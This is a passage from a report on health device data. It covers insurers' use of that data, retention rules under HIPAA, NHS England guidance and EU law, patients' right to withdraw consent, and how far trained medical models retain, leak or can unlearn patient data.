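Lawmakers could ban particular uses of device data, much as the EHDS bans using its data to exclude people from insurance. A ban would help most with life and disability insurance, where applicants can hardly refuse to hand over their records. But people who are charged higher premiums seldom learn which record was responsible, so a regulator would have to inspect how insurers set their prices. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether insurers could still reward applicants for good records. If so, insurers might assume that applicants who kept their records private had bad ones.

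Restricting access would avoid some of these problems by keeping data from insurers who might misuse it. A doctor could read the patient's data card and tell the insurer only whether the patient had met the threshold. Doctors would then have more paperwork and would have to notice struggling patients themselves. The police could still get a warrant for the card or the doctor's records, and a life insurer could still ask applicants to authorise access.

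Neither remedy would necessarily have got Umansky his mask. If most of his nights were like the two the supplier mentioned, his doctor would have had to report that he had missed the threshold. A ban would have helped only if it covered refusals to pay for equipment, and insurers would defend such refusals as a normal part of managing costs.

For breathing machines, changing the payment rule would probably help patients more. Insurers could replace a bad mask before judging how much the patient uses the machine, or give the patient more than 90 days. Oren Cohen, a sleep physician at Mount Sinai in New York, told The Hospitalist that the 90-day and four-hour rule "seems arbitrary", though he thought people who had not used a machine for years should give it up.

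### Records that would show how much harm is done

The Kaiser study estimates how many patients would fail Medicare's threshold, but not how many lose their cover or stop treatment as a result. Patients cannot easily find out what happened to their data either. Under HIPAA, they can ask for a report of disclosures, but the report can leave out disclosures made for treatment, payment or health care operations, and any the patient authorised. A report to Schmidt could therefore have left out everything his supplier sent to his insurer.

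To measure the harm, suppliers and vendors would need to log each disclosure, including the recipient, the data sent, the legal basis and whether the patient knew. For disclosures to employers, the log would also need to include whether anyone who made decisions about the worker's job had seen the data. Insurers would need to record any refusal, price change or offer of help that followed, and the result of any appeal. Vendors could publish how many police requests they receive and how many came with a warrant, as many internet companies already do.

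With such records, researchers could compare Medicare patients who reached 20 nights in their best 30-day period with those who reached 21. The two groups should be almost equally ill and equally used to the machine, but only the second keeps its coverage. Differences in their treatment and hospital admissions a year later would show the effect of losing coverage. The researchers would have to check whether unusually many patients reached exactly 21 nights, since those who know the rule, or whose supplier reminds them of it, may make an extra effort to meet it.

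## How long data are kept and whether consent can be withdrawn

Insurers, employers and the police can obtain device data only while someone still has them. Deleting the data therefore protects patients against all three, but only if every copy is deleted, and there are usually several copies of a recording.

Suppose Abbott's Assert-IQ records a possible pause in a patient's heartbeat. A phone sends the episode to Abbott's cloud before newer episodes overwrite it in the implant's limited memory, and the clinic adds the result to the medical record. If the AI misjudges the episode and the cardiologist reports the mistake, Abbott may need another copy for its safety files. A version without the patient's name may go into a research data set, and a model trained on that data set may retain traces of the recording. Each copy has its own retention period, and deleting one does not delete the others.

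### Minimum and maximum periods

Rules on medical records mostly set minimum periods, because a later doctor or a court may need the record. US hospitals must keep records for at least five years under the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.24* (2020). Home health agencies must keep theirs for five years after discharge, or longer if state law requires it, according to the eCFR. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records. It protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, but a clinic may destroy the record as soon as state or other law allows, according to HHS's *Am I required to keep the decedent's information for 50 years*.

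NHS England's *Appendix II* sets longer minimums. Hospitals must keep most adults' records, including X-rays and scans, for eight years, records of long-term illness for 20 and cancer records for 30, with shorter periods after a patient's death. If the cancer record is part of the patient's main record, the hospital must keep the whole main record for the longer period. A routine wrist X-ray could therefore stay in the archive for decades because the patient also had cancer.

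| Rule | Type of limit | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital rules | Minimum | 5 years | Medical records |
| NHS England's schedule | Minimum | 8, 20 or 30 years for most adults | Medical records, including scans |
| HIPAA's rule for contractors | Maximum, where feasible | End of the contract | Identifiable data the vendor holds for a clinic |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Minimum | 10 years after the last device is sold, or 15 for implants | Technical files, not patients' records |
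| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Minimum | 6 months | System logs, which may contain patient data |
| GDPR | Maximum | As long as the purpose requires | All identifiable data |

Under HIPAA, every contract between a clinic and a vendor must require the vendor to return or destroy patients' data when the contract ends, if feasible (*45 CFR § 164.504*, 2018). If this is not feasible, the vendor must continue to protect the data and may use them only for the purpose that prevents their return or destruction. HHS gives the example of a vendor that must keep the data to comply with another law.

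The vendor's duty to return or destroy the data arises only when the contract ends, and a hospital may renew its contract for decades. The duty also covers only identifiable data. If the contract allowed the vendor to de-identify scans for its own use, the vendor can keep the de-identified copies, and probably any model it trained on them.

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers that sell devices in the EU to keep their technical files for years after sales end. If a company sold an implant from 2025 to 2035, it would have to keep the file until at least 2050, which is 15 years after the last sale and 25 years after the first patients received theirs. The file documents the device's design, testing and safety, and may summarise evidence from patients' recordings. But the rule does not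 generally justify keeping every patient's recordings for 25 years.

The GDPR limits how long personal data can be kept but does not set a fixed number of years. A clinic that must keep a scan for eight years needs another reason to keep it longer. Research can justify longer storage if the controller applies suitable safeguards. NHS England warns sexual assault referral centres that they cannot keep records indefinitely just in case someone brings a legal claim. The same reasoning should apply to a vendor that keeps heart recordings in case they prove useful.

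A clinic's duty to keep a record does not justify keeping a second copy elsewhere. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance on tools that record consultations, tells clinics to delete information from temporary storage once it reaches the patient's record. Some older record systems cannot delete individual records. NHS England accepts that hospitals using them can only make expired records inaccessible when they retire the system, so "deleted" may sometimes mean that staff can no longer open the file.

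### What vendors and clinics say about retention

Abbott's app notice does not make clear how long the company keeps a patient's recordings. With tools that record consultations, the period can depend on the clinic, so two clinics could use the same product and keep recordings for different lengths of time. Accurx, a British company that sells one such tool, describes itself as a processor. It fills in key parts of the data protection assessment and leaves the clinic to complete it. NHS England tells clinics to give suppliers clear instructions on storage and to choose tools that can delete recordings automatically.

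NHS England suggests that clinicians tell patients, "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." But it allows clinics to keep recordings longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A clinic that does so should change the suggested wording, which would otherwise be false.

The vendor in the New York consent study seems to have planned to keep recordings for much longer. A doctor told Lawrence and colleagues that, according to the product team, the vendor would store them for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. The doctor was uncomfortable with this. One patient worried less about a leak than about the possibility that the information would "permanently be on record somewhere".

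The longer a clinic keeps recordings, the more of them a breach can expose. If a clinic records 20,000 consultations a year and deletes each recording after a month, a hacker who broke in would find about 1,600. The hacker would find 20,000 if the clinic kept recordings for a year, and 160,000 if it kept them for the eight-year minimum for medical records.

### Why a manufacturer might need old recordings

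Safety is the best reason to keep data for a long time, but the data needed depend on the safety task. For a recall, the clinic or manufacturer needs to know which patient has which serial number, but does not need patients' heart recordings. Recordings are needed when a fault develops slowly, such as when a sensor detects less of the heart's signal each year.

Checking an AI model for errors also requires recordings, including those the model rejected. If Abbott kept rejected episodes for only a month, nobody could later find out whether its AI had rejected true episodes more often in women or in patients with heart failure.

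A random sample could answer many of these questions. Suppose the AI removed a million episodes, of which 2% were real. Experts who reviewed a random 10,000 would normally estimate that share at between 1.7% and 2.3%, and the company could delete the other 990,000. The sample would be too small for rare errors, because a mistake that affects one removed episode in 10,000 would appear in it only about once. It also would not help an injured patient whose missed episode had been deleted.

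Such a patient might have a legal use for the data. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a regulator that believes a device has caused damage must, on request, help the patient obtain the manufacturer's documentation, subject to data protection rules and usually to the protection of trade secrets. The documentation shows how the device should have worked, so the patient may also need the recording to show what the device actually did.

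The argument for early deletion is that nobody can predict who will want the data later. A recording kept for safety could end up with the police, or with another company if the manufacturer is sold. Some clinicians in New York also worried that lawyers could demand recordings of consultations, which might reveal complaints the doctor had not dealt with. But a patient whose doctor overlooked a symptom might well want the recording kept.

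Keeping consultation recordings for a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise. Patients would have time to read the note and challenge it while someone could still check it against the recording. Heart monitor recordings used in care probably need to be kept longer, along with a random sample of the rejected episodes.

### Copies outside the schedule

A retention schedule works only for copies the hospital knows about and can delete. After the accidental upload at Loma Linda in May 2026, the hospital group asked the AI platform to delete the file. Loma Linda University Health (2026) did not say in its 27 July notice whether the platform had complied.

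Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). OpenEvidence is an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions. The block prevents more uploads from the hospital's network but does not retrieve anything already sent.

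Whether a hospital can insist on deletion depends largely on its contract with the service provider. Without one, it may have to rely on the provider to delete data voluntarily. OpenEvidence offers individual clinicians a HIPAA agreement, but MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that such agreements do not cover the hospital group's data. MaineHealth had tried to negotiate its own contract but had not reached acceptable terms. USA Health likewise tells employees that, without a signed contract, a service's promise to delete data does not make an upload acceptable.

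The number of copies could be large. ICT&health cites a study that counted 271 million queries to OpenEvidence from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. If one query in 1,000 contained details of an identifiable patient, that would be 271,000 entries. The true share is unknown, and hospitals with suitable contracts may permit some of these entries. But doctors find these tools useful, so a hospital that bans one without offering an approved alternative may lead them to use it on their own phones.

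### What a patient can withdraw

Under the GDPR, a patient can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops future use that relies on consent, but does not make past use unlawful. The patient can also ask the controller to erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. The controller must normally tell anyone it has shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

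The right to erasure has large exceptions. A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for a legal duty, certain public health purposes or a legal claim. It can also refuse if erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it. NHS England notes that the right may not apply to data used to provide care. If a clinic has already recorded a consultation on the basis of implied consent, the patient's later refusal applies only to future use of the recording tool, but the patient can separately object to continued storage.

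Asking for a copy can delay deletion, because NHS England tells clinics to pause any deletion of a patient's data once that patient has requested access. A patient who wants both a copy and early deletion should probably request them together.

US patients have fewer rights. They can revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing, but this doesn't affect anything the hospital has already done in reliance on it. HIPAA gives them no right to have records erased, and if a hospital didn't need authorisation to de-identify a scan, the patient has nothing to revoke. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives people a right to have their data deleted, including from backups and by companies that received it, but the act exempts most data from clinics.

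The table assumes that a patient with a heart monitor had agreed to product development, withdraws that consent and keeps using the device.

| Copy | What normally happens after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Implant and clinic's medical record | Both stay, because the patient's care requires them |
| Vendor's copy for the clinic | Stays while the clinic needs it for care |
| Safety file | Stays if the law requires it |
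| Research data not yet used | The vendor can delete them if it can still find them |
| Results of a finished study | Stay |
| Trained model | Stays in use unless the vendor replaces it or a regulator intervenes |

Patients can withdraw their data only if the data can be found, which is impossible once every link to the patient has been removed. Keeping a code that links the data to the patient makes withdrawal possible, but the data are less safe than if every link were removed. A trusted third party could hold the code, as the EHDS allows for data released under its permits.

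### What a trained model retains

A trained model consists of numbers adjusted during training and does not normally store recordings as separate files. Researchers use two main tests to check whether the model still contains traces of individual patients' data.

A membership test checks whether a particular recording was in the training data. The tester, who already has the recording, gives it to the model and measures how confident the answer is. Models are often more confident about recordings they trained on. Because some recordings are easier than others, a careful tester also trains comparison models, some with the recording and some without it, and sees which group the model being tested resembles.

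How much a successful test reveals depends on the training data. An employer would learn little from finding out that someone's X-ray helped train a general model. But if the model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, the same result would reveal a diagnosis. Average scores can also hide the patients at greatest risk, since a test that does little better than guessing overall may still succeed for someone with a very unusual scan. The attacks on medical models that Hellmich reports suggest that the risk is not purely theoretical.

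In an extraction test, researchers check whether a model can reproduce its training data. Dar and colleagues (2025) applied one to image generators in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*. They trained the generators on CT, MRI and X-ray images, produced artificial scans and used another network to search for close copies of real ones. On average, the generators copied about 37% of the training images, and about 69% of the artificial scans were copies of a real patient's scan. Larger data sets and smaller models reduced copying, while training for too long increased it.

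These figures are alarming for a hospital that plans to share artificial scans as a safe substitute for real ones. They are less worrying for most authorised devices, which classify images instead of generating them. Abbott's filter only labels an episode as true or false, so its ordinary output cannot contain another patient's recording. Someone who obtained the model's internal numbers could try to reconstruct a recording, but that is harder.

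Models trained on written or coded medical records fall between these cases. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to distinguish memorisation from ordinary medical inference, because a model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes has not necessarily memorised anything. They found that the model leaked more when the tester already knew more about the patient. If a tester needs a dozen exact test results to extract one more fact, the practical danger is small, except perhaps where that fact is a diagnosis the patient has kept secret.

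Before any patient withdraws consent, vendors can reduce the traces that patient data leave in a trained model. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained models with differential privacy, which limits each patient's influence on the model. Even a weak version prevented the reconstruction attacks they tried, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Weak protection may not stop someone from testing whether a patient's data were used in training, but this result makes it hard to justify training without any differential privacy.

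### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR's right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB said in its December 2024 opinion that authorities must decide case by case whether a model does. A model is anonymous if the chance of extracting a training patient's data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

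A developer that claims its model contains no personal data has to document that claim. Relevant evidence includes how it selected and reduced the training data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against membership, extraction and reconstruction tests. It is not enough to point out that the model is made of numbers. Dar and colleagues' generators would probably not meet this standard, but a small classifier that withstood serious tests might well do so.

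A patient who withdraws consent has no right under the GDPR to be removed from a model if nobody can realistically learn anything about them from it. This is defensible as a privacy rule, but it will not satisfy a patient who objects to helping a company build its product, because the company still benefits from their recording.

### Removing one patient from a model

The most reliable way to remove a patient's recording from a trained model is to delete the recording and train the model again from the start. The new model cannot retain anything from the recording, provided the vendor also removes it from any earlier model that the new one builds on. The cost of retraining depends on the model's size and how often patients withdraw. If a vendor trained a model on data from 100,000 patients and 0.5% withdrew each year, it would receive about 500 requests a year, or more than one a day.

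*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to remove a patient's data from a trained model with less computation. The developer divides the patients into separate groups, trains a small model on each and combines the models' answers. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that patient's group. With 20 groups, one withdrawal would require about a twentieth of the work. The method saves less when requests are handled together, because 42 withdrawals in a month would on average affect about 18 of the 20 groups. Each small model also learns from fewer patients, which can reduce accuracy, especially for rare diseases.

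Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the recording, for example by making it less confident about that recording. It is hard to prove that this worked. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes et al., 2024) found that commonly used membership tests overstated the protection, and that tests designed for each record still found traces. Some methods even made other records easier to detect, so one patient's withdrawal could expose another patient who had not withdrawn. The study did not test medical devices, but a vendor that wants to rely on approximate unlearning should have to pass the stricter, per-record test.

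### Changing a model that doctors already use

Regulators authorise a medical device with a particular model, so retraining that model without a patient's data may require another review. Removing one patient's data from a set of 100,000 will rarely change the results much, but the manufacturer still has to check. In the United States, a change plan that the FDA has already approved may cover the retrained version. Otherwise, the manufacturer must assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, submit the new version for review. In the EU, a significant change may need approval from the outside body that assessed the device. Hospitals that postpone the update will continue to use the old model.

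If patients could withdraw their recordings from the test data, nobody could reproduce the published accuracy exactly, and an auditor would have less to examine when something went wrong. There is a reasonable case for keeping test recordings under strict control until the device's technical file expires, as long as patients are told before they consent.

A vendor does not need a withdrawn patient's recordings to train its next model, so it could leave out all patients who have withdrawn when it trains the next scheduled version. With yearly updates, a patient might wait up to a year, plus time for testing and installation. The consent request should give the date when the new version is expected to be in use, or say plainly that the vendor has no plan to retrain.

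Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did so with the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data. The European Data Protection Board says European authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if that is not enough, the whole data set or the model, provided the order is proportionate. This gives companies a strong reason to get permission before training, since they could lose the product as well as pay a fine.

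Deleting a medical model can hurt the patients who depend on it. Suppose a company had unlawfully trained a filter as effective as Abbott's, which removed 81% of false AF episodes in tests. If a regulator ordered the filter deleted, a clinic that had been reviewing 19 false episodes a week would have 100 to review, and staff might overlook a real episode among them. The regulator could instead set a deadline for a lawfully trained replacement and bar the company from selling the old version to new clinics until then.
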